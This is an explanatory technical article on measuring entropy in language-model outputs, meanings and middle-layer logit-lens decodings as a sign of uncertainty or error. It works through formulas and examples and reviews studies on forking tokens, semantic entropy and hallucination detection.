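# Entropy of neural network activations and outputs as a sign of uncertain or unusual behaviour

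## What entropy measures, and where a network offers a distribution to measure

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 for the study of communication. Researchers now compute it on neural networks, especially language models, which generate text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every word or word piece that could come next. A chatbot states a wrong date as fluently as a right one, and researchers hope that a number computed from the model's probabilities or its inner workings might distinguish the two. Some also hope to use unusual entropy values to detect when a model is processing something out of the ordinary.

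Both hopes depend on having a distribution to measure, because entropy is a property of a distribution. Most of what a network computes internally is not a distribution.

### Entropy and the effective number of options

For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −ln p, which is zero if the outcome was certain and large if it was improbable. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) note in *Entropy-Lens* that Shannon proved entropy is the only function, up to a change of scale, with a few properties that one would want from a measure of disorder.

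Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The most likely answer contributes 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.03 nats, and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 4.61, or about 0.05 nats. The entropy is about 0.17 nats. If each answer had a probability of 0.25, the entropy would be ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture than a value in nats. It gives the effective number of options, meaning how many equally likely outcomes would have the same entropy. This is 1.2 for the lopsided case and exactly 4 for the even one. In *Entropy and diversity* (2006), Jost argues for this conversion in ecology, where the same formula measures the variety of species in a habitat, and objects to treating the raw entropy as if it were already a count. A forest with sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as one with eight, yet its entropy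 is 4 bits against 3. Comparing two language models by the ratio of their entropies misleads for the same reason. A fall from 2.77 nats to 1.39 halves the entropy but cuts the effective options from sixteen to four.

Distributions with very different shapes can have the same effective number. If one token has probability 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over 50,000 others, the first token contributes 0.09 nats to the entropy. Each of the others has a surprise of 13.1 nats, so together they add 0.1 × 13.1, and the total comes to about 1.41 nats. That is about the same as the entropy of four equally likely options, even though one token has probability 0.9 and each of the others has probability 0.000002.

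A family of measures named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi lets the analyst turn the weight of such a tail up or down:

H_α = ln(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon's formula. Values below 1 give extra weight to rare outcomes, and values above 1 to common ones. At α = 2, the distribution with the long tail drops to 0.21 nats, or 1.2 effective options, while four equal options stay at 1.39 nats for every α. Jost favours Shannon's version because it alone weights each outcome by exactly its frequency. The choice of α may matter less in practice than this example suggests. Ali and colleagues, who compute entropies layer by layer in language models, obtained equivalent results over a range of α that includes the Shannon case.

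Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so relabelling the outcomes does not change it. Ali and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the tokens in a vocabulary have no natural order and a mean or variance over them would be meaningless. However, entropy also does not reflect how much the outcomes differ in meaning. A model that splits its probability evenly between "sofa" and "couch" has the same entropy, 0.69 nats, as one that splits it evenly between "guilty" and "innocent".

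Some papers also rescale the entropy. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) divides it by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so that every model's value falls between 0 and 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the divisor is 10.8, and a distribution split equally among four tokens has a rescaled entropy of 0.13. Readers therefore need to know what a paper divided by before they can judge whether an entropy of 0.13 is low.

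### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the design that most current language models use. The outline here follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At each position in the text, this vector is the first term of the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Layers pass information to later layers only through this sum.

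A layer adds to the stream in two steps. The first is attention. Each of the layer's several attention heads scores the current position against itself and all earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds to the stream a blend of information from those positions, mixed according to the weights. The second step is a feed-forward network, which treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The numbers just after the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. Interpretability researchers also use "activation" more broadly, for any number that the network computes between input and output.

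Before each step, the network normalises the vector to a standard size. It usually does this by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Models such as Llama 2 leave out the subtraction.

After the last layer comes one more normalisation, and then a multiplication by the unembedding matrix. This yields one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

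pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but multiplying every logit by the same factor can change them a lot. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 0.83 nats. Doubling them to (4, 2, 0) keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 and lowers the entropy to 0.44 nats. Output entropy can therefore change a good deal while the top-ranked token stays the same.

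### Making a distribution out of activations

The basic transformer produces probability distributions with a softmax in two places, the attention heads and the output. Its other activations are vectors whose entries can be negative and need not sum to one. Calculating entropy for these vectors requires choosing a way to convert them into probabilities, and the result depends on that choice.

The entropy of an activation vector depends on how the vector is converted into a probability distribution. For the toy vector (3, −2, 1), a softmax gives an entropy of 0.40 nats, dividing the absolute values by their sum gives 1.01, and dividing the squares by their sum gives 0.83. Doubling every entry lowers the softmax entropy to 0.09 but leaves the other two unchanged. None of these is the true entropy of the vector, since each measures something different, so a paper that reports "activation entropy"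 needs to state which conversion it used.

One could also measure how a single neuron's values spread over many inputs. Those values are continuous, which complicates the measurement. Shannon left the continuous case to the last instalment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) and warned that it brings "a few new effects". The simplest workaround is to sort the values into bins and count them, but the result then depends on the bin width. Halving the width adds roughly 0.69 nats if the values are smoothly distributed.

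The recipe is also a sensible way to measure concentration, in which case the entropy has nothing to do with uncertainty. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) assigns each layer a number for how much its attention changed during further training, divides these numbers by their total and takes the entropy of the result. A high value means that the change is spread over many layers. The paper does the same with scores for how much each layer matters to the output. Their entropy is substantially lower, so the important components are in few layers.

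The main choices are these:

| Outcomes | Source of the probabilities | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Softmax after the last layer | Probability is spread over many next tokens |
| Meanings | Shares of sampled answers that mean the same thing | The answers differ in content |
| Tokens decoded from a middle layer | The model's own output step, applied early (the logit lens) | No token dominates yet at that depth |
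| Earlier positions in the text | One attention head's weights | The head blends many positions |
| Values of one neuron over many inputs | Counts in bins, or a fitted density | The neuron's value varies widely |
| Neurons of one layer on one input | Activation sizes divided by their sum | Many neurons share the activity |
| Main directions of many activation vectors | Eigenvalues of a similarity matrix, divided by their sum | The vectors point in many different directions |

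The eigenvalues in the last row measure how much of the variation in a set of vectors lies along each of its main directions. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses their entropy to help identify informative layers in two open models. Here too, high entropy does not indicate uncertainty.

The entropies in these rows are not interchangeable, even when researchers compute them on the same run of the same model. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) tracked attention entropy and output entropy while small models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Attention entropy rose in every model as the answers went on, but output entropy rose only in Gemma and Qwen and fell in the DeepSeek and LLaMA models.

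*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), gives a reason to expect such differences. It sorts measures of uncertainty by whether they take in the separate additions to the residual stream, the stream itself, the token probabilities, or the meanings of the answers. Each of these determines the next, but each step loses information. Summing the additions removes the record of which component made each one. Normalisation discards the length of the vector. Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording, which may help, because a model can phrase one stance on an opinion question in dozens of ways, spreading out its token probabilities while the meaning stays the same. The survey also gives an opposite example, in which a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result although its internal state lies close to a direction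 associated with uncertainty.

Limited access narrows the choice further, because companies that offer a model only through an online interface may not release the full output distribution, let alone the activations. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways round this. One is to sample many generations and estimate the distribution from their frequencies. The other is to run the text through a separate open model, which takes less computation but measures the second model's uncertainty about the first model's words.

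### Uncertain and unusual

A prediction is uncertain when its distribution is spread out. An input or computation is unusual when it differs from those in a reference set, which someone has to choose. A prediction can be uncertain when nothing about the input or computation is unusual, and the reverse can also happen.

The phrase "They named the baby" is ordinary, but the entropy of the next token is high because hundreds of names could follow. (Whether this spread comes from real variety in the world, called aleatoric uncertainty, or from gaps in what the model has learned, called epistemic uncertainty, is a separate question.) Entropy can also be close to zero when the input is unusual. If a page repeats the word "turnip" three hundred times, a language model will typically put almost all its probability on another "turnip".

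*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) distinguishes entropy, a property of the distribution before the token arrives, from surprise, which is measured on the token that actually arrives. With four equally likely options, every token has a surprise of 1.39 nats, equal to the entropy. With probabilities of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the entropy is only 0.17 nats, but each of the rare tokens has a surprise of 4.61 nats. The most surprising tokens can therefore arrive where entropy is low, and an alarm triggered by high entropy would miss them. Surprise can also miss strange text, since each new "turnip" on that odd page is what the model predicted.

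### Probes and AUROC

Measuring entropy requires no examples of right and wrong answers, unlike training a probe, the main alternative. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the answer is correct. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Researchers then test it on examples held out of training. Success shows that the activations contain information this kind of classifier can extract, but not that the model itself uses that information.

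Most studies that compare a probe with an entropy score report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation. For example, suppose wrong answers are the positive cases, and three of them have entropies of 2.0, 0.9 and 0.3, while two correct answers have entropies of 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

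AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the cases, so a high AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold for an alarm or how many of the alarms will be false. Entropy and the effective number of options have the same AUROC because one always rises with the other.

Liang and colleagues used both tools to test how much looking inside the model helps. They trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct, first from features of the meanings of twenty sampled answers, then adding token probabilities, residual-stream vectors and single components in turn. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 0.871 with meanings alone to 0.884, 0.908 and 0.910. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination, it rose only from 0.796 to 0.807. The sampled answers already contained most of the information these probes could use, though sampling twenty answers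 takes far more computation than reading activations once. The residual stream helped most on wrong answers to which the model had given high probability.

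## Entropy of the next token, of whole answers and of their meanings

A language model computes a new probability distribution over its vocabulary before every token it writes. The entropy of that distribution is the token entropy:

H_t = −Σ p_t(v) ln p_t(v)

Here p_t(v) is the probability of vocabulary token v at position t, given the prompt and everything written so far. Entropy is calculated from the whole distribution at that position, so the same word can be sampled from a distribution with almost no entropy in one sentence and from one with very high entropy in the next.

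Token entropy also depends on the temperature, a number that most systems divide the logits by before the softmax. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the logits, which cut the entropy of the three-token example above from 0.83 to 0.44 nats. Token entropies are therefore comparable only at the same temperature. This is less of a problem in practice because the OpenAI interface and common open software typically return log-probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature the user chose for picking tokens, as Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*.

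### From one token to a whole answer

Most answers run to several tokens. The entropy of the distribution over complete answers follows from the chain rule:

H(answer) = Σ_t E[H_t]

Each term is the token entropy at position t, averaged over the texts the model could have written before t, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the first is A or B with equal probability. The first token contributes 0.69 nats of entropy. The second token is certain after A, but after B it is one of four equally likely tokens, which gives an entropy of 1.39 nats. Because B occurs only half the time, the second token contributes 0.69 nats on average, and the total is 1.39 nats. Calculating the entropy directly from the five complete answers, one with probability 1/2 and four with probability 1/8 each, gives the same total.

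A real model has too many possible answers to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Researchers instead estimate the entropy by sampling some answers and averaging their surprise. An answer's surprise is the sum of the surprises of its tokens, which the model computes as it generates them. A single sample can give a poor estimate. In the toy example, each sampled answer has a surprise of either 0.69 or 2.08 nats, while the average over many samples approaches 1.39.

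Longer answers tend to have higher total surprise because they have more tokens. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.8, a surprise of 0.22 nats. In another run it writes a six-token sentence with the same content, and each token has probability 0.9. The sentence has a surprise of 0.63 nats, although each of its tokens was more probable than "Paris". Length normalisation divides the total by the number of tokens, which gives 0.22 for the single word and 0.11 for the sentence.

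After this correction, the adjusted probabilities of all possible answers no longer add up to one, and Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) call the step a heuristic in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*. The correction can also hide uncertainty about a single important token. If a model gives four dates equal probability, the entropy at that token is 1.39 nats, but if the other nineteen tokens in the sentence are nearly certain, the average is only 0.07 nats.

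### Forking tokens

Such lopsided sequences are normal. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They measured the entropy of more than a million tokens of its reasoning. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had one above 0.672. This is a fairly low cut-off for "high entropy". If the logarithm is natural, as it usually is in such code, a 60-to-40 choice between two words exceeds it.

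To find out which words appear at high-entropy positions, Wang, Yu and colleagues calculated the average entropy of each token that occurred more than a hundred times. Connecting words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because" had the highest averages, along with words that open a derivation, such as "suppose" and "define". Word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest. The researchers call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens because they think the reasoning branches there.

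They tested this view by giving the forking tokens their own temperature. At each step, their program divided the logits by one temperature if the entropy exceeded 0.672 and by another if it did not. Lowering the temperature of the forking tokens hurt AIME scores much more than lowering that of the other tokens. Raising the temperature of the forking tokens gave substantially better scores than raising that of the other tokens, which could reduce the output to nonsense. Part of this result was to be expected, because a lower temperature barely changes the choice of a token whose entropy is already close to zero, while raising the temperature of 80% of all tokens gives the model many more chances to garble a word or miscopy a number.

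The training experiment is better evidence. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes the tokens of correct solutions more probable and those of wrong solutions less probable. Wang, Yu and colleagues compared this standard training with a version that computed the update from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over sixteen attempts per problem.

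| Starting model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Mean of six tests, all tokens | Mean of six tests, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Discarding four-fifths of the tokens did not lower the average score, and the two larger models improved. Training the 8B model on only the discarded tokens made it substantially worse. The AIME gains look large partly because each year's set has only thirty problems, so 7.7 points is a little over two problems. On MATH500, where the 32B model already scored close to the maximum, it gained half a point. There is little evidence from outside the Qwen family. A run on Llama-3.1-8B went in the same direction, but both versions scored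 so low that Wang, Yu and colleagues call the result less convincing.

Reinforcement learning also left most of the forks in place. In the 14B model, about 87% of the positions with the highest entropy were the same before and after it. The original training on text seems to determine these positions, and reinforcement learning then mainly changes the model's predictions at them.

Perhaps only a small share of high-entropy tokens are decisions about how to solve the problem. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified planning tokens without using entropy. They collected phrases of three to five tokens from correct solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the largest number of solutions. They counted every token in these phrases, such as "Let's try a different approach",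 as a planning token. More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others may reflect only different ways to word a step or set out a calculation.

The rarity of planning phrases explains some of that low figure. If they made up 3% of all tokens, and 30% of all tokens counted as high-entropy, then at most one high-entropy token in ten could be a planning token, even if entropy flagged every planning token. The phrase list is also deliberately incomplete. A lone "however" is a fork under the June definition, but it is a planning token only if it is part of a listed phrase. Even so, anyone who used token entropy to find the turning points of an argument would have to discard most of the tokens it flagged.

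Wang, Xu and colleagues then strengthened the training signal on planning tokens. This raised a 4B Qwen model's score on AIME 2025 from 60.0 to 65.1, though a Llama model scored lower on two of six tests. They mainly compared their method with ordinary training and with a version that rewards entropy at every token, so their results don't show whether planning tokens or forking tokens are the better target. Rewarding entropy at every token did badly, leaving a 7B model at 57.4% on MATH500, against 77.6% for ordinary training. Both groups attribute this to disturbing the many tokens that ought to be predictable.

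### Semantic entropy

A choice between wordings, such as "sofa" and "couch", raises the entropy of a whole answer too, even when the meaning is settled. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring entropy over meanings instead. Semantic entropy takes four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true the other must be true as well. For the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", "Paris" and "It's in Paris" entail each other. "It's in Paris" entails "It's in France" but not the reverse, so those two stay apart.
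3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy of the totals.

If a model is sampled ten times and gives five different phrasings, twice each, the entropy over strings is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, is 0 if all five phrasings mean the same thing. If three phrasings name one city and two name another, the answers split six to four and the semantic entropy is 0.67 nats.

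The chain rule accounts for the difference. String entropy equals semantic entropy plus the average entropy of the wording within each meaning. In the six-to-four case, the wording contributes 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 2, or 0.94 nats, and 0.67 + 0.94 = 1.61. Semantic entropy keeps the first part and drops the second, so it can never exceed the string entropy. (Wang, Xu and colleagues also use the name "semantic entropy", but for the spread of planning phrases across a model's solutions, which is a different quantity.)

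The example estimated the probabilities from counts, which is the simpler method. Ciosek and colleagues call this the histogram estimator, and it works even when a provider releases only text. Their rescaled estimator uses the probabilities that the model gave to the sampled strings. If the three phrasings for the first city have probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and the two for the second have 0.04 and 0.01, the totals are 0.35 and 0.05. Dividing each total by their sum gives 0.875 and 0.125, with an entropy of 0.38 nats instead of the 0.67 from counts.

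The rescaled estimator can also be normalised for length, because the probability of a string falls as it gets longer. Ciosek and colleagues tested it with and without normalisation on twelve combinations of model and question set. The version without normalisation had the higher AUROC in ten of the twelve with two samples per question, but the normalised version had the higher AUROC in eleven with five samples. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and Ciosek and colleagues do not say which version is better.

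The method became widely known through *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which developed it into a detector for confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes the typical case, in which a model lacks the knowledge a question calls for, answers anyway, and contradicts itself from one sample to the next. Semantic entropy detects this inconsistency. A model that repeats the same false claim in every sample has a semantic entropy of zero, and such confident errors fall outside the method's stated aim.

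Farquhar and colleagues have a model answer each question ten times at temperature 1.0, and use the entropy of those ten answers as a warning about a separate answer, which the model gives at the lower temperature of 0.1. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently beat token-level confidence measures in this work, on both short questions and longer texts, and accuracy rose when the system declined to answer questions with high entropy.

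Ciosek and colleagues followed the same protocol, after fixing bugs in the code that generated the data, and report AUROCs for three models on four question sets. With five samples per question, the histogram estimator scored between 0.69 and 0.87. For every combination of model and question set, it beat both the probability of the low-temperature answer and asking the model whether its answer was true. The margin varied widely. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.73 against 0.59 for answer probability with Llama-2-7b-chat, but 0.69 against 0.67 with Mistral-Small-24B, a newer and larger model.

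### The costs of sampling and grouping

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. The number of comparisons needed to group them by meaning grows with the square of the number of answers. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 90 checks, because each of the 45 pairs must be checked in both directions.

A second model usually makes these comparisons, and its errors change the result. *Shed-Hd* (Vathul, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the language model DeBERTa trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose all ten answers in the earlier example mean the same thing, but the second model fails to match one of the five phrasings with the others. The answers then form groups of eight and two, and the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats when it should be 0. If the model instead treats "1912" and "1921" as equivalent, the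 entropy is too low because answers that disagree are grouped together.

Some answers are hard for any judge to group. "Paris" and "Paris, on the Champ de Mars" answer the question identically, but strict two-way entailment separates them because the second includes an extra fact. This happens more often with longer answers. The definition also requires groups that don't overlap, but a judge's verdicts may be too inconsistent to produce them. For example, it may match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Ciosek and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that every string has exactly one meaning.

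### Estimating semantic entropy from fewer samples

The histogram estimator is crude when samples are few. With two answers it can take only two values, 0 if they agree and 0.69 if they do not, and with five answers it can take only seven. Two answers that agree give 0 whether the model would repeat that answer 99% of the time or only 60%.

Ciosek and colleagues replace the single guess with a range of possibilities. Their Bayesian method starts from a prior belief about how probability might divide among K meanings, updates it with the number of samples cⱼ that fell into each meaning, and takes the average entropy under the updated belief. In its basic form the belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, and the average has an exact formula:

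E[H] = ψ(A + 1) − Σ (aⱼ / A) ψ(aⱼ + 1), with aⱼ = α + cⱼ and A = Σ aⱼ

The constant α sets the strength of the prior, and ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function related to the logarithm. With two possible meanings and α = 1, the estimate is 0.46 nats if two samples agree and 0.25 nats if ten agree. The histogram estimator gives 0 in both cases.

The full method adds an estimate, learned from 200 example questions, of how many distinct meanings to expect. It also uses the probabilities of the sampled strings, since a meaning must be at least as probable as all its sampled phrasings combined. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95, the entropy is close to zero and more sampling would add little. The estimator is therefore often competitive even when it has only one sample and there is nothing yet to group.

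The belief also has a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, so the program can draw more samples for hard questions and stop early on easy ones. On average, the method needed 59% as many samples as the earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC. It helps most when there are very few samples. On TriviaQA with Llama 2, it scored 0.74 with two samples and 0.76 with five, while the histogram scored 0.67 and 0.73. With Mistral, the advantage at five samples was negligible (0.691 against 0.688).

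### Scores from a single answer

Other researchers give up sampling altogether and return to token entropy. (Semantic entropy probes also avoid it, by predicting semantic entropy from a model's hidden states.) Moslonka and colleagues define the entropy production rate of an answer as the average of its token entropies:

EPR = (1/T) Σ_t H_t

Here T is the number of tokens. By the chain rule, the sum estimates the entropy of the whole answer from one sample, and the rate is that estimate divided by T. Moslonka and colleagues compute it in bits, using only the most probable candidates at each position because OpenAI's interface returned at most twenty. In 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-24B, the ten most probable candidates typically left out less than 0.01% of the probability.

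On TriviaQA, the entropy production rate separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.81 across four models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. It did better than SelfCheckGPT, a method that compares ten sampled answers, on three of the four. Each score took about 80 microseconds to compute, compared with at least ten seconds for SelfCheckGPT.

The average can still hide a single uncertain token, so Moslonka and colleagues developed a trained version. It gives separate weights to the most probable candidate, the second most probable and so on, using each rank's average and largest contributions to the entropy across the answer. With weights fitted on labelled TriviaQA answers, the AUROC rose to between 0.82 and 0.86 on TriviaQA, but was only 0.65 to 0.73 on WebQuestions, a different set of factual questions.

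Both versions did better at a narrower task, detecting answers that a model had given without the document it needed. The untrained rate scored between 0.73 and 0.91 and the trained one between 0.82 and 0.94, although the test used only fifty questions about one company's annual report. False alarms came from uncertainty about style and sentence structure, especially near the start of an answer. Unlike an average of token entropies, semantic entropy removes this kind of variation.

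Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, examine the whole distribution of token entropies in an answer, not just the average. They paired ten models with eight question sets, generated 500 answers for each pair, and compared the pooled token entropies of false answers with those of correct ones. The distributions differed significantly in 72 of the 80 pairs, but the differences were small, with the two cumulative curves at most 10 percentage points apart in the median pair.

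They then subtracted each group's mean and tested again to see whether the distributions also differed in shape. All 80 pairs now differed, which they take as evidence of an independent signal in the shape. This result deserves some suspicion, because the test found more differences after one had been removed. Token entropies cannot fall below zero, and in the Qwen reasoning texts half of them were almost exactly zero. If these answers have a similar spike near zero, subtracting two slightly different means moves the spike to two slightly different places, and the test will detect that gap.

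Their detector ranks an answer's average token entropy and its highest token entropy against the token entropies of a reference set, then takes the geometric mean of the two percentile ranks. An answer whose average is at the 80th percentile and whose peak is at the 99th scores √(0.80 × 0.99), or 0.89. The reference set can contain only correct answers, but using all answers, which requires no labels, works almost as well.

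The gain over plain averaging is small. On TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini, the label-free detector scored 0.64 and length-normalised entropy scored 0.62. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they scored 0.72 and 0.73 respectively. These scores come from the same 500 answers that supplied the reference set, though this overlap matters less for a version that never sees the labels. Villani and colleagues note that the method weakens on answers shorter than ten tokens.

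In their comparison, length-normalised entropy from a single answer had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all eight question sets with GPT-4o-mini and on five of the eight with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This contradicts the claim that the entropy of meanings consistently predicts errors better than the entropy of tokens. The two lines of work differ in their models, decoding settings and methods of labelling errors, any of which could change the ranking.

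The order of the entropies may carry information too. Vathul and colleagues trained a small network on the ordered entropies of the first 64 tokens in each answer from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They measured performance by macro-F1, a score out of 1 that balances missed errors against false alarms. On biomedical questions the network scored 0.70, against 0.61 for semantic entropy with ten samples, and it still scored 0.65 when trained on other subjects. On TriviaQA semantic entropy scored higher, at 0.73 against 0.69. The network gave most weight to the early part of each answer, where Moslonka and colleagues found that uncertainty over style caused the most false alarms.

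## Entropy of the predictions decoded from each layer

Token entropy describes only the network's final distribution over tokens. Two predictions with the same final entropy may have formed in different ways, and some researchers hope that earlier layers contain signs of uncertainty or error that the output lacks. Measuring token entropy in those layers requires a distribution over tokens, but a middle layer has only the residual stream.

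### The logit lens

nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, proposed decoding a middle layer's residual stream with the model's own output step, as if that layer were the last. This technique, the logit lens, has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the residual-stream vector h_ℓ at one position after layer ℓ.
2. Apply the normalisation that the model uses after its last layer.
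3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U to get the logits.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities with a softmax.

As a formula:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U Norm(h_ℓ))

The entropy of p_ℓ is the logit-lens entropy of layer ℓ. The entropy profile, a term from Ali and colleagues, is the list of these entropies from the first layer to the last. Its last entry is the ordinary token entropy, because at the last layer the lens repeats the model's own output step.

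Suppose a model has three layers, a residual stream of two numbers, and a vocabulary of "Paris", "London" and "Rome". The logit for "Paris" is twice the first number, the logit for "London" is twice the second, and the logit for "Rome" is minus their sum. Normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, as in Llama models.

| After layer | Residual stream | Paris | London | Rome | Entropy (nats) |
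|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The entropy profile is (0.44, 0.74, 0.46). The first and last layers have nearly the same entropy but give the highest probability to different cities, so we can't tell from a profile which token is most probable.

Without the normalisation in step 2, the logits after layer 3 would be 6, 2 and −4, and the entropy would be 0.09 nats instead of 0.46. An unnormalised profile therefore partly measures the length of the vector at each layer. The formula in Ali and colleagues' paper omits the normalisation. This may be shorthand, but anyone comparing profiles from different papers should check the code.

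nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. The top tokens in the early layers were either nonsense or rough guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. Around the middle of the network there was usually a fairly good guess, which the later layers refined. After "GPT-3, an aut", for instance, the leading continuation was at first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive".

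Some predictions appeared very late. One test text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", which made the second "plasma" easy to predict, but the lens ranked it low until the last few layers. The earlier layers must have carried some information about the word, since the model did produce it, but not in a form the lens could decode. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" for this reason, and warned that the activations probably contain other information that decoding them into tokens leaves out.

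### Why a middle layer may be unreadable, and the tuned lens

A middle layer doesn't have to use the same coordinates as the output. nostalgebraist points out that one could build a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at each layer. The rotations would lose no information, but the lens would return nonsense.

The toy model shows how this affects entropy. Suppose a second model differs only in how it stores an intermediate result. Its vector after layer 2 is rotated a quarter turn, to (−1, 1) instead of (1, 1), and its third layer adds (4, 0) instead of (2, 0) to compensate. Both models end at (3, 1) and give the same output. But after layer 2 of the second model, the lens gives "London" a probability of 0.87, and the entropy is 0.44 nats instead of 0.74.

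There is some reason to expect real transformers to use the same coordinates in every layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. nostalgebraist offers this as an explanation of why the logit lens works on GPT-2, but other models may not have the same tendency.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, examined where the lens fails. They start from the fact that the model's real logits depend on the current vector plus everything that the later layers add:

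logits = W_U Norm(h_ℓ + F_{ℓ+1} + … + F_L)

Here F_k is the vector that layer k adds. The logit lens sets all these vectors to zero. If the later layers add roughly the same large vector whatever the text is, the lens leaves out a constant that the model relies on.

Belrose and colleagues found a cruder failure in BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, and in the smallest OPT model, which has 125 million parameters. In more than half the layers, the top token was often the input token, which is the one the model had just read. In GPT-2, though, nostalgebraist had found that the early layers almost never resembled the input. The lens gave BLOOM's input token a very high probability at many layers, which makes the entropy there low. Low entropy in a middle layer can therefore mean either that the model's prediction of the next token is nearly final or that its residual stream still resembles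 the input token.

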